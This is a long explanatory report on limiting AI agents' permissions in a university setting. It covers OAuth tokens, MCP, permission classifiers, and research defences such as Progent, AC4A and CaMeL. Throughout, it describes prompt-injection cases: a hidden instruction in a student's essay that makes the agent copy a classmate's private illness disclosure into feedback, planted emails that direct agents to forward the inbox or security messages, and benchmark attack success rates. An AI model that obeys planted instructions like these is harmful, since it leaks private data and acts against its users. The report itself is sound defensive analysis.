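| iss | issuer | the gateway accepts tokens only from the university's identity service |
| sub | subject, the person whose authority the agent uses | the TA |
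| act | actor, the program now using that authority | the feedback agent |
| aud | audience, the system that may accept the token | another campus system should reject it |
| authorization_details | the permission itself | read submissions in one course |
| cnf | confirmation, a fingerprint of the program's key | a copied token fails without the key |
| iat and exp | times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970 | one hour from midnight UTC on 7 October 2026 |
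| jti | the token's own number | staff can find it in a log or revoke it |

The actor field makes this token exchange a delegation. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the TA and the gateway cannot see that an agent is involved. That would reproduce the problem the University of Missouri System complained about with Canvas tokens. With delegation, the gateway can log that agent 12 read an essay for TA 4471. Canvas's log would still show only the gateway's service account, so an investigator would need both logs.

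If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, another exchange can put the second agent in the actor field and list the first inside it. Under the standard, the gateway bases its decision on the TA and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only as a record.

A midnight deadline is a problem because the TA may be asleep and the agent needs current proof that she signed in. RFC 8693 allows the identity service to issue a refresh token for work in the user's absence, but this brings back the theft problem. The university could instead keep her approval on file and issue a new token at each deadline, but then it would have to protect a standing grant. The simplest answer is to let the agent wait until she signs in the next morning, which seems acceptable for draft feedback.

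### Revoking a token

Revocation works only if the receiving system can detect it. The gateway can quickly check the sample token's signature and expiry by itself, but it would keep accepting a revoked token until the hour was up. To prevent that, the gateway can check each token with the identity service, which adds a request each time, or the identity service can send out a warning when it revokes a token. Okta backs an industry profile called IPSIE that covers both shared warnings and a common way of revoking tokens.

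After the Drift theft, Salesloft could invalidate all the affected OAuth tokens by replacing the keys it managed centrally. But customers who had connected Drift to other products with ordinary API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, inside each product.

The response was also disruptive. As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform too, although investigators found no more than limited reconnaissance there. Sales staff could not import records from Salesforce, and their activity no longer appeared in it. Drift itself was offline from 5 to 16 September. A university that can revoke one agent's token for one course can cut off access with much less disruption.

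### Standards, drafts and products for agents

The OAuth standards above were finished before most universities had AI agents. Newer work applying them to agents is at very different stages of completion.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect AI products to outside tools and data. A program that offers such tools is called an MCP server. The 25 November 2025 version of the protocol makes authorization optional but sets OAuth rules for servers that use it over the web. When an AI product requests a token, it must specify which server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. The server also must not forward the product's token to another system, because that system might trust a token that wasn't meant for it, a risk known as the confused deputy problem.

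If a token's scope is too small for a request, an MCP server can refuse it and name the missing scope, which the product can then ask for. This suits dynamic permission because the agent can start with little access. But MCP's rules do not require a Rich Authorization Request or an actor field. A server can follow them and still hand out a scope that covers every course.

Cross App Access, which Okta promotes, connects two applications that share an identity service. The TA signs in to the agent's application as usual. That application then requests a signed statement addressed to the second application from the identity service, and exchanges it at the second application for an access token. An administrator decides which applications may connect, so the TA sees no separate permission screen. The underlying IETF document, which its OAuth working group adopted in 2025, was still a draft.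 It advises against issuing a refresh token, because the application can go back to the identity service instead.

Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID as a preview in 2025. It gives each agent its own identity in the organization's directory, with a person as its sponsor. An administrator can give the agent a package of permissions with an end date. This is narrower than a standing account, but the grant is still static until that date.

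Microsoft also sells just-in-time access, in which a person is eligible for a powerful role but has to activate it for a few hours, sometimes with another person's approval. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, programs cannot hold eligible roles because they cannot complete the activation steps. So an agent needs either an active assignment with a time limit or a person who activates the role and delegates the work.

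Work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and took comments until 2 April. The centre proposed a project and asked which existing standards, such as OAuth and MCP, the project should use, but it set no requirements. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, nevertheless tells organizations to expect growing compliance demands from NIST's work on agents and other initiatives.

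The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Privilege is the first of the five groups of risk in the guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarizes the advice as deploying agents gradually, limiting them to low-risk tasks, and enforcing strict privilege controls and human oversight. A person should still approve high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

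The advice to choose low-risk tasks needs care, because a task can sound low-risk when the access granted for it is not. Drift answered visitors on websites, but its tokens could open years of support correspondence at some companies. The advice can also rule out tasks for which access is narrow. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that agents should ideally handle only non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, would exclude student essays however narrow the token.

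| Work | Status | What it offers the feedback agent |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests | published IETF standards | a token naming the TA, the agent, the course and the operation |
| DPoP | published IETF standard | a token that fails without the program's key |
| MCP authorization | published specification, November 2025 edition | a token for one named server |
| Cross App Access | product feature based on an IETF draft | connections that an administrator controls |
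| Entra Agent ID | Microsoft product | a separate identity with a sponsor |
| NIST's concept paper | proposal for a project | no requirements |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | government guidance | advice on privileges and oversight |

### Where narrow tokens fall short

A token can limit an agent only in ways that the system receiving it can enforce. RFC 9396 standardizes the outer form of a request, but each system defines its own types. The type "course_submissions" works only because the university configured its gateway to recognize it. Adding "for drafting feedback" would not limit the agent further, because the gateway can't check what the agent does with an essay after retrieving it.

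The gateway itself still needs a static grant to access Canvas, perhaps through a service account that can read submissions in every participating course. Someone who stole that account's credential could bypass the narrow tokens. Drift was in the same position on a larger scale, since it stored tokens for hundreds of organizations in one place. The gateway helps only if the university protects it better than TAs protect their laptops. That seems likely, but a break-in at the gateway would be worse.

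Short-lived tokens also make the identity service more important. If the service goes down on a deadline night, the agent cannot get a token, whereas a 90-day Canvas token would keep working. An attacker who controlled the service could issue valid tokens for any course.

A narrowly scoped token also causes refusals. The sample token does not cover the marking rubric, so the TA would have to notice the gap and approve another permission, or the agent might draft weak feedback without the rubric. One such refusal is a nuisance, but if it happens in every course, the identity staff will probably be asked for a broader default.

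The agent can also be misused within its permitted scope. An instruction hidden in one essay could still lead it to leak the other HIST 210 essays through another tool, and an hour is enough time for that. The gateway could cap the number of essays it releases, but a class of 60 needs a cap of at least 60, which still allows every essay to be copied.

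## Predicting permissions from the text of a task

A token that covers one course for one hour still depends on a good decision about what it should permit. A person can make that decision by hand for one TA with one routine job, but not when hundreds of people give agents different jobs every day, so institutions assign permissions by role instead. Several researchers have therefore tried to have software infer permissions from the request.

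*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares role-wide and task-specific permissions. Limiting an agent to its user's role cut its risk-weighted access by 27.9%. Adding a model that predicts what each task needs raised the reduction to 84.4%, but in about a fifth of the tasks, the model also withheld access the task needed.

### Six hundred tasks at an invented company

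The tasks come from an earlier paper by the same independent researcher, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), which describes a fictional software company called TechCorp with a written policy and six departments, including Engineering and Legal. A language model generated 600 requests that TechCorp employees might make, some with typos or written in a panic at the end of a quarter. The prompt for this step left out the list of permissions so that the list could not influence the requests. In a second pass, a model labelled each request with the smallest set of permissions it required.

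The 15 permissions include reading the company database, sending email outside the company and making web requests. Each matches a credential or limit that a system could apply. Noyan sorted them into three tiers of risk, with four high-risk permissions weighing 3 each, eight medium-risk ones 2 each and three low-risk ones 1 each, so an agent that holds all 15 has a total weight of 31. The weights are a ranking of danger, and nobody measured them against actual losses.

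To check the labels, one reviewer relabelled 60 tasks without seeing the model's answers and then settled the disagreements. Judged against the reviewer's final labels, the model got the full set of permissions right for 85% of the tasks. In the other 15%, the usual error was a missing permission. The later experiment's answer key used the same kind of label.

The exercise also showed how easily a written role can leave out permissions that ordinary work requires. In the first version, 46 requests needed a permission that the department's role lacked. For example, Engineering, Security, and Data and Analytics could not read email, and Finance could not use the company's issue tracker. Noyan widened some roles and clarified the policy where a request should have been handled differently. When he generated the tasks again, three mismatches remained.

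### One task through the three layers

The first layer is a role ceiling, a fixed list of the permissions each department may ever hold. The list is the same for every task in a department.

The second layer, the task classifier, uses the text of the request and the user's department to give each of the 15 permissions a confidence score. A permission passes only if its score clears a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. Noyan's recommended thresholds are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The agent has no part in this step, so it cannot argue for more access.

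The third layer removes forbidden combinations. An agent that can read private records and also send web requests could copy the records to an outside site. Noyan wrote three rules by hand from TechCorp's policy:

- If the agent can read the database and make web requests, it loses web requests, except in Data and Analytics.
- If it can read the database and send outside email, it loses the email, except in four departments whose work requires both.
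- If it can read uploaded files and make web requests, it loses web requests in every department.

An analyst in Data and Analytics might ask an agent to combine sales figures from the company database with live exchange rates from the web. The task needs two permissions, database reading and web requests, and each has a weight of 3.

| After this layer | Weight left | Weight removed | Share removed |
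|---|---|---|---|
| none, all 15 permissions | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| role ceiling | 22 | 9 | 29.0% |
| task classifier, if it is right | 6 | 25 | 80.6% |
| forbidden combinations | 6 | 25 | 80.6% |

The third layer changes nothing here because the first rule exempts the analyst's department. The task would have failed at the first layer under TechCorp's original roles, because Data and Analytics had no web access until Noyan revised the list.

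If the classifier mistakenly withholds web requests, the analyst doesn't get her exchange rates. But the share removed rises to 90.3%, because only database reading remains, with a weight of 3.

Granting too many permissions can also break the task. If the classifier adds permission to read uploaded files, which weighs only 1, the third rule removes permission to make web requests. The agent's remaining permissions have a total weight of 4, the share removed is 87.1%, and the task fails again.

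### What each layer removed

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The role ceiling alone removed an average weight of 8.65 out of 31, or 27.9%. The classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 26.15, or 84.4%.

The extra 0.2 points came from two tasks in which the ceiling blocked a permission that the task needed and the classifier had granted. The classifier alone under-granted on 21% of the test tasks, so the combined system under-granted on 23%.

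Noyan treats the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% as the loss from assigning access by role. The gap looks somewhat larger than it would be in practice because it is measured from a starting point of all 15 permissions, and an institution that already uses roles doesn't give every agent all of them. Measured from the role ceiling, the classifier removed 17.5 of the remaining 22.35, or 78.3%. This figure is more relevant to a university with working roles, and it is still a large reduction.

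Before running the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using such a system to block access in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a permission they needed, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions.

### The small classifier against Claude Haiku 4.5

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic. Haiku's instructions included the list of permissions and six worked examples.

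The small classifier scored 0.881 and Haiku scored 0.886 on a measure that balances over-grants and under-grants, but they reached these similar scores in different ways. In the table, excess risk is the average weight of the unneeded permissions a task received.

| Thresholds for high, medium and low risk | Small classifier: under-granted tasks | Precision | Excess risk | Haiku 4.5: under-granted tasks | Precision | Excess risk |
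|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.941 | 0.42 | 22% | 0.895 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 0.53 | 14% | 0.865 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 0.63 | 11% | 0.842 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 0.97 | 10% | 0.697 | 2.88 |

At the recommended thresholds, Haiku gave seven more tasks in every hundred all the permissions they needed, but it also granted 38 more points of excess weight across those hundred tasks. That is more than five points for each additional fully covered task, equivalent to nearly two unneeded high-risk permissions.

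Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a refusal. If a colleague can add the missing permission in a minute, the small classifier's caution causes little delay. If the agent works overnight with nobody to ask, a missing permission may waste the whole run, so Haiku looks better. Haiku's loosest setting is a poor choice either way, because it saves only one more task per hundred while more than doubling the excess risk.

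Noyan concludes that the model in charge of permissions doesn't need to grow along with the agent it supervises. The comparison supports this only weakly, because Haiku was the smallest model of its generation and was given six examples, while the small classifier had 500. A stronger model, or Haiku with more examples, might have met the standard.

The small classifier has practical advantages. An institution can run it on its own machines, so requests, which at a university may name a student, do not leave the institution. Its behaviour stays fixed until somebody retrains it, whereas Anthropic could update Haiku and shift the balance between refusals and risk. It is probably faster too, but Noyan did not time the two on the same hardware.

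Permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the small classifier's over-grants and about a third of the excess risk. Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the model, because one permission covers both harmless and sensitive data. A university would have the same problem with a permission to read course messages, which would cover both a question about a deadline and a student's explanation of an illness.

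Under-grants, by contrast, were spread over twelve permissions, so no single repair would fix them. The best repair Noyan tried used a fixed list of allowed cases to decide when to permit outside email. It raised precision to 0.940 and cut under-grants from 21% to 18%, but this was still well short of the standard.

### What the forbidden combinations add

The third layer removed nothing in any of the six settings when it ran behind the small classifier, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan argues that a backup can show its value only when the layer in front of it fails, and tested this by removing the classifier. Each agent then held every permission in its department's role ceiling, except those the rules removed.

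| Department | Weight before and after the rules | Reduction | Legitimate tasks newly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 to 23 | 11.5% | 9 of 150 |
| Data and Analytics | 22 to 19 | 13.6% | 28 of 90 |
| Security | 26 to 23 | 11.5% | 20 of 90 |
| Customer Success, Finance, Legal | unchanged | 0% | none |

In Data and Analytics, removing 13.6% of the weight blocked 31.1% of the tasks. The exchange-rate task would be one of them. Every role includes permission to read uploaded files, so the third rule removes web requests from every analyst's agent, even when no one has uploaded a file.

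Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one half of the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore proposes checking combinations while the agent works, and refusing the second half of a pair only when the agent tries to use it after the first. In theory, this would avoid nearly all the needless refusals, but nobody has tested it. An attacker who got around the check could also still reach the credential.

Exempting some departments from the two database rules also matters. When Noyan applied the rules to every department, with a working classifier in place, they removed permissions in seven of the 100 test tasks, and six of those removals were wrong. Weighted access removed rose from 84.4% to 85.0%, while under-granted tasks rose from 23% to 28%.

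### What the 84.4% leaves out

As the exchange-rate task showed, the headline measure rises when the system wrongly refuses something, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan says that readers should consider the measure together with the under-grants.

After the three layers, an average weight of 4.85 remained for each task. Over-grants accounted for 0.53, so about 4.3 belonged to permissions the tasks needed. A perfect system would have kept those and also restored the permissions that 23 tasks were missing. Even if each of those tasks lacked only one low-risk permission, a perfect system could have removed no more than 85.3% of the original weight. The tested system came within a percentage point of that limit while leaving nearly a quarter of the tasks without permissions they needed, so the measure is a poor indicator of whether people can get their work done.

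Surapani and colleagues want tests of least privilege to measure false denials, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks stopped. Noyan measured false denials. The experiment compared lists of permissions with labels, without an agent carrying out the tasks, so we don't know how much time people would spend dealing with missing permissions.

The test set is also small. With 100 tasks, an under-grant rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 30%. Noyan compared the threshold settings on those same 100 tasks, which probably makes the recommended setting look slightly better than it is. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may have learned what each department usually needs and little about how to interpret a request.

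All 600 tasks are synthetic, and none was written to mislead the classifier. The most serious weakness is therefore untested: an attacker who can influence a task's description can make the classifier grant too many permissions. An instruction hidden in a student's essay would not affect the classifier, which sets permissions before the agent opens the essay. But if a TA pastes a student's email into her request and adds "please deal with this", the student's words become part of the task description. If the email asks for a corrected grade, the classifier may add permission to edit grades. The role ceiling would limit the damage, but it would still allow grade editing under Canvas's default TA role.

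Deciding permissions in advance also causes trouble with honest tasks. In Noyan's example, an agent asked to investigate a fault seems to need only the fault report. After reading the report, it needs the source code, and then it has to run the code to reproduce the problem. A classifier that sees only the first request must either grant more permissions than the request seems to need or stop the agent halfway.

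### Three other ways to derive a permission

Conseca, a prototype from Google, replaces a fixed list of permissions with a policy written for each task. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave a language model the user's request, the tools' documentation, and context that the developer had marked as trusted, such as file names and colleagues' addresses. The model never receives the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could plant instructions. It writes a rule for each command, with a reason that a person can check, and ordinary code enforces the rules.

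In the paper's example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The agent may not delete anything. This policy is more specific than a general permission to send email, which is all a TechCorp agent could get.

They tested the prototype on 20 made-up office tasks involving files and email, and averaged five runs.

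| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Refused inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.0 | no |
| fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| fixed, no changes of any kind | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

To test the refusals, they planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws to an employee. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Conseca completed almost as many tasks as the permissive fixed policy, which gave no such protection. Still, the evidence is limited to one planted email and a weak agent that failed six of 20 tasks even without restrictions.

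Conseca's policy-writing model can't predict which permissions a task needs when they depend on text it has not seen. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", the model has to write a policy without the email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the design assumes this model is safe, which weakens the design's guarantees. Tsai and Bagdasarian do list the model among the parts they trust.

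*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver instead of a language model to choose an agent's permissions. It starts from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish, and treats a scope as broader if it allows more commands. The agent submits a plan of the commands it intends to use. The solver then finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, and the user approves any scopes the agent does not already have. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks each command before passing it on.

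MiniScope's evaluation used synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook, Slack and Zoom. When language models chose the scopes in place of MiniScope's solver, proprietary models reached 70% to 83% optimality and open-source models 20% to 34%. MiniScope added between 1% and 7% to the running time. The solver also identified six connectors in real products that had more access than they needed.

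MiniScope's approval prompts place a burden on the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the share of confirmations ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Security also depends heavily on these prompts, because the plan comes from an untrusted agent. If hidden text has misled the agent, the solver will find the smallest permission for the wrong plan, and the user has to notice that the plan is wrong.

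"Smallest" can be ambiguous too. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. An agent that needs a marking rubric might find it with permission to read either a course's files or its assignment pages. If neither permission includes the other, the choice depends on how the designers rank them.

MiniScope also can't set limits finer than the OAuth scopes it works with. PAuth tries instead to authorize the exact action. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. A finer scope can't express that payment, because nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance. The structured requests of RFC 9396 could carry the amount, but the agent would then need a new authorization for each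 step.

Under PAuth the task goes to both banks as well as to the agent, and the check works as follows:

1. Chase's own language model translates the task into the one payment it should expect, with the amount written as a formula: the Citi balance divided by four.
2. Citi returns the balance in a signed record, which the agent cannot alter.
3. The agent asks Chase to make the payment and includes the signed record.
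4. Chase does the sum. If the balance is $400, it accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It refuses $101, or $100 to anyone else, unless the user explicitly agrees.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 hostile calls in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. It accepted all the tasks and blocked all the hostile calls. Of the tasks, 44 needed at least three calls, and a careful user would have had to inspect each of those calls under ordinary confirmations.

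The perfect score depends on the generous assumptions that every task is unambiguous, that the user has checked its wording, and that each service's model translates it correctly. "Pay a quarter of my balance" is unambiguous, but "give the weaker students more detailed comments" is not. Surapani and colleagues warn that this way of dividing up a task can be ambiguous or open to manipulation. Every service would also need a language model and a way to sign its answers, so a university could not use PAuth with Canvas unless Instructure or a gateway supplied both.

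*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys the field and compares systems by what each one depends on. It treats enforcing rules on single calls, as in Progent and AC4A, as a separate problem. The four systems discussed here depend on quite different things.

| System | It derives the permission from | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier | the request and the user's department | someone slips text into the request, or the task changes direction |
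| Conseca | the request and trusted context | the model misjudges what is appropriate, or the need appears only in untrusted text |
| MiniScope | the agent's plan | the user approves a bad plan, or the scopes are too broad |
| PAuth | the request, as each service translates it | the request is vague, or a service translates it wrongly |

The published results don't rank these systems, because each test used different tasks and counted different things.

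### No test with university tasks

None of these four evaluations used university tasks. Noyan's tasks came from an invented software company, Conseca's from an office computer and PAuth's from consumer and workplace services. Some of MiniScope's ten applications are common on campuses, but none is a learning management system or student information system. Outshift's *ASTRA*, a public dataset for matching tools to the text of a task, doesn't cover university tasks either, since its synthetic tasks use 12 enterprise tool servers.

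A TechCorp employee belongs to one department and has one role ceiling, but a graduate student may teach in one course and take another, so her ceiling has to depend on which course the request concerns. If she asks an agent to "summarize this week's essays", the classifier must identify the course before it can decide on permissions.

A university could build its own test fairly easily. Training a small classifier takes minutes, so most of the work would be collecting and labelling realistic requests. At two minutes each, 600 requests would take a member of staff 20 hours. The labelling would also show whether staff agree on what a task requires, which Noyan's single reviewer could not establish.

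The refusals would be a bigger problem. If the 23% rate carried over to a campus where people gave agents 1,000 varied tasks a week, the agents would lack a needed permission for about 230 of those tasks. Staff can find this out in advance with the observe-only mode in Noyan's design. The agent keeps every permission its role allows, and the system records each action it would have refused. People can finish their work while the staff count the mistakes, but the agent has all the access of a static grant during the trial.

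## Checking each action against a rule

Once a person or a model has chosen an agent's permissions, a program has to refuse any action outside them. The submissions gateway would do this by reading a token. Two research systems, Progent and AC4A, place the check between the agent and its tools, where it can cover the details of each action just before it happens. Both apply the rules with ordinary code, so no language model decides whether a particular action is allowed.

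### Progent's rules

An agent acts through tool calls. Each call names a tool and gives it arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write rules about both. A rule has four parts:

- An effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid".
- The name of one tool.
- Conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, or match a pattern in text.
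- A fallback for blocked calls. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. The default message gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments.

When the agent calls a tool, Progent selects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules first. It checks the call's arguments against each rule's conditions in that order and applies the first rule whose conditions are met. If no rule's conditions are met, Progent blocks the call.

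Fixed rules don't work well when an agent discovers what it needs as it works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in a particular email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The jobs are to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the agent needs three more tools. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, a tighter rule can limit messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows that, so Progent blocks it, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

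A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools. It can also propose changes after a tool call. It first decides whether the rules might need to change, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it receives the returned text in a second prompt and proposes new rules.

That text may contain an attack, so Progent checks the proposal first. A solver, a program for settling logical questions, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If not, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval, although the user can set Progent to approve or deny every such request automatically. In the tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

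An institution can also write permanent rules that take priority over the rules the model writes. If a university used a permanent rule to ban grade changes, the ban would still apply even if the model wrote a bad rule or a TA approved one.

### Attacks blocked and tasks completed

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. AgentDojo plants an attacker's instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads, then measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

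Shi and colleagues first published their paper in April 2025 and revised it in 2026. They used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules.

| Setting on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| no defence | 39.9% |
| the first rules, never updated | 2.5% |
| rules updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| a person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

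The first rules accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. The zero in the last row depends on the researchers' assumption that a careful reviewer would never allow payments to just anyone or accept an attacker's address. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of the useful tools. Rules written by hand stopped these attacks too.

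Agents seem to complete nearly as many tasks with Progent as without it. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's tasks without attacks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. It completed 87.6% of the tasks without Progent, and the same share with Progent when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rules, the agent completed 82.5%.

The drop from 39.9% to 1.0% is less relevant to current agents, which are harder to fool. Claude Sonnet 4 carried out only 6.8% of the attacks with no defence, and 0.5% with Progent. Sharma and colleagues found that a standard AgentDojo attack never worked on their undefended agent, so they couldn't use it to measure how much a defence helped.

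The AgentDojo test was also easier than a university's job in that its permanent rules let the agent use any read-only tool the researchers considered non-sensitive. At a university, reading the wrong student's file is a breach, so very few read-only tools would count as non-sensitive.

### AC4A's tree of resources

Progent attaches its rules to tools, so if an agent can get an essay through either a tool that opens submissions or one that downloads a whole course, each tool needs its own rule. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead, so the same permission applies however the agent reaches it.

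AC4A arranges an application's resources in a tree. A calendar has years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, usually read, write or create, and it covers everything below that place. Permission to read June 2026 therefore includes 29 June but not 1 July. For the TA's agent, a Canvas tree might run from courses to assignments to submissions, and the permission would look like this:

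```
Course(hist-210)::Assignment(?)::Submission(?), read
```

The question marks stand for any assignment and any submission. A permission to read the whole course would be shorter, but it would also cover grades and messages if they were branches of the same course.

The application's developer gives AC4A a function that uses a call and its arguments to determine which permission the call requires. For example, a request for events from 1 to 31 January 2024 requires permission to read January 2024. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent has from those the call requires, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If AC4A refuses the call, a dashboard shows the user which permissions were missing.

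AC4A also covers agents that work in a web browser, which Canvas's token rules don't. A configuration file links parts of a page, such as a calendar grid or a "Save" button, to the same permissions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every listed part the agent may not use. Unlisted parts stay visible, so if Instructure added a grades panel to a page, the agent could read it until somebody updated the file.

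The evaluation consists of two demonstrations with GPT-5.4-mini. In the first, a tic-tac-toe game, AC4A hid the history of past games until the user granted read permission, and blocked deletion until the user also granted write permission. In the second, an agent used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet to book a flight. Permission to read June 2026 did not let the agent read July or add an event on 29 June. It needed separate permissions to book the chosen flight and to read the credit card.

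These demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real websites, but Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and measured no attacks. The demonstrations also leave open who should choose the permissions, a choice that can greatly affect how many tasks the agent completes. When Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write AC4A's permissions from the user's request and the tool descriptions, the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo fell from 85.6% to 50.5%. When Haiku 4.5 wrote them, the rate was 39.2%. Reshabh Sharma is the first author of both papers, so there is little reason to suspect bias against AC4A.

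AC4A's permissions also last until somebody removes them. If a user lets an agent change one event on a certain day, the agent can later delete another event on that day. Although AC4A checks every action, the permission it checks against is still a static grant.

### Three calls by the feedback agent

The TA's agent needs to read submissions in HIST 210 and save drafts until the term ends, say on 18 December 2026. It must not change grades. In a simplified version of Progent's notation, the rules could be:

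```
forbid  update_grade     when { true }
allow   read_submission  when { course == "hist-210" and today <= 20261218 }
allow   save_draft       when { course == "hist-210" and today <= 20261218 }
```

Progent would block grade changes even without the first line, because it blocks any call that no rule allows. The line is a safeguard in case somebody later adds a rule that allows them. Checking the date takes extra work, because Progent's conditions test only a call's arguments and the published rule language has no clock. The university's software would have to add today's date to every call in a way the agent can't alter.

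Suppose the agent makes three calls on 7 October.

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_submission`, HIST 210, student 104 | allowed | the course and date are right |
| `update_grade`, HIST 210, student 118, new grade A | refused | the first rule forbids every grade change |
| `save_draft`, HIST 210, student 118, with text taken from student 104's essay | allowed | the course and date are right |

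The third call is harmful. Student 118 has hidden an instruction in his essay that tells the agent to quote a classmate's work in its comments. The agent has already read student 104's essay, which describes her mother's illness, and it copies a passage from that essay into his draft feedback. If the TA sends him the draft without noticing, he learns about the illness.

Each step was legitimate on its own, since the agent was supposed to read her essay and to write comments for him. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on. The rule for saving drafts checks the course and date, but it cannot check whose information the text contains. A rule that searched for a text pattern could catch a student number but would miss a paraphrase.

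Steps that are harmless on their own can also add up to more than an agent was permitted to do. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the job to two other agents with permission to buy one each. Each obeys its limit, but together they buy two. A single agent can also buy two if its first purchase goes through but the confirmation is lost and it tries again. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the item before buying it. The submissions gateway would have this problem if it allowed 60 essays per agent and the TA ran two agents.

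A tighter rule could prevent the leak to student 118. After the agent reads student 104's essay, Progent could narrow the rules to that student. But moving to the next student would then count as an expansion, and the TA would have to approve 59 expansions in a class of 60. She could instead restart the agent for each essay, with no memory of the other essays and with rules limited to that one student. This is the simplest fix, but the agent could no longer compare essays to keep its comments consistent.

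### Following the data

Information-flow control deals with the third call by tracking where information came from. The system labels each piece of data when the agent reads it. Anything the agent produces from that data inherits the label, which the system checks before the result goes anywhere.

Student 104's essay might carry a label that restricts it to her and the TA. A draft that uses the essay would inherit the restriction. When the agent tried to save that draft as feedback for student 118, the system would refuse because the label doesn't include him. This check wouldn't depend on detecting the hidden instruction or interpreting the passage.

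CaMeL, a system that Google Research released in 2025, separates planning from data handling. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Other software runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on, and checks the values at each tool call. Text inside an essay can affect a draft's wording, but it can't add a step to the plan.

The trade-off is that CaMeL blocks more useful work. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, it lowered the completion rate from 86.6% to 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 77.3% to 73.2% with Haiku 4.5. With Sonnet 5, CaMeL also blocked 41.5% of calls that were legitimate for the task but not strictly needed at that point, while Progent blocked 22.7%.

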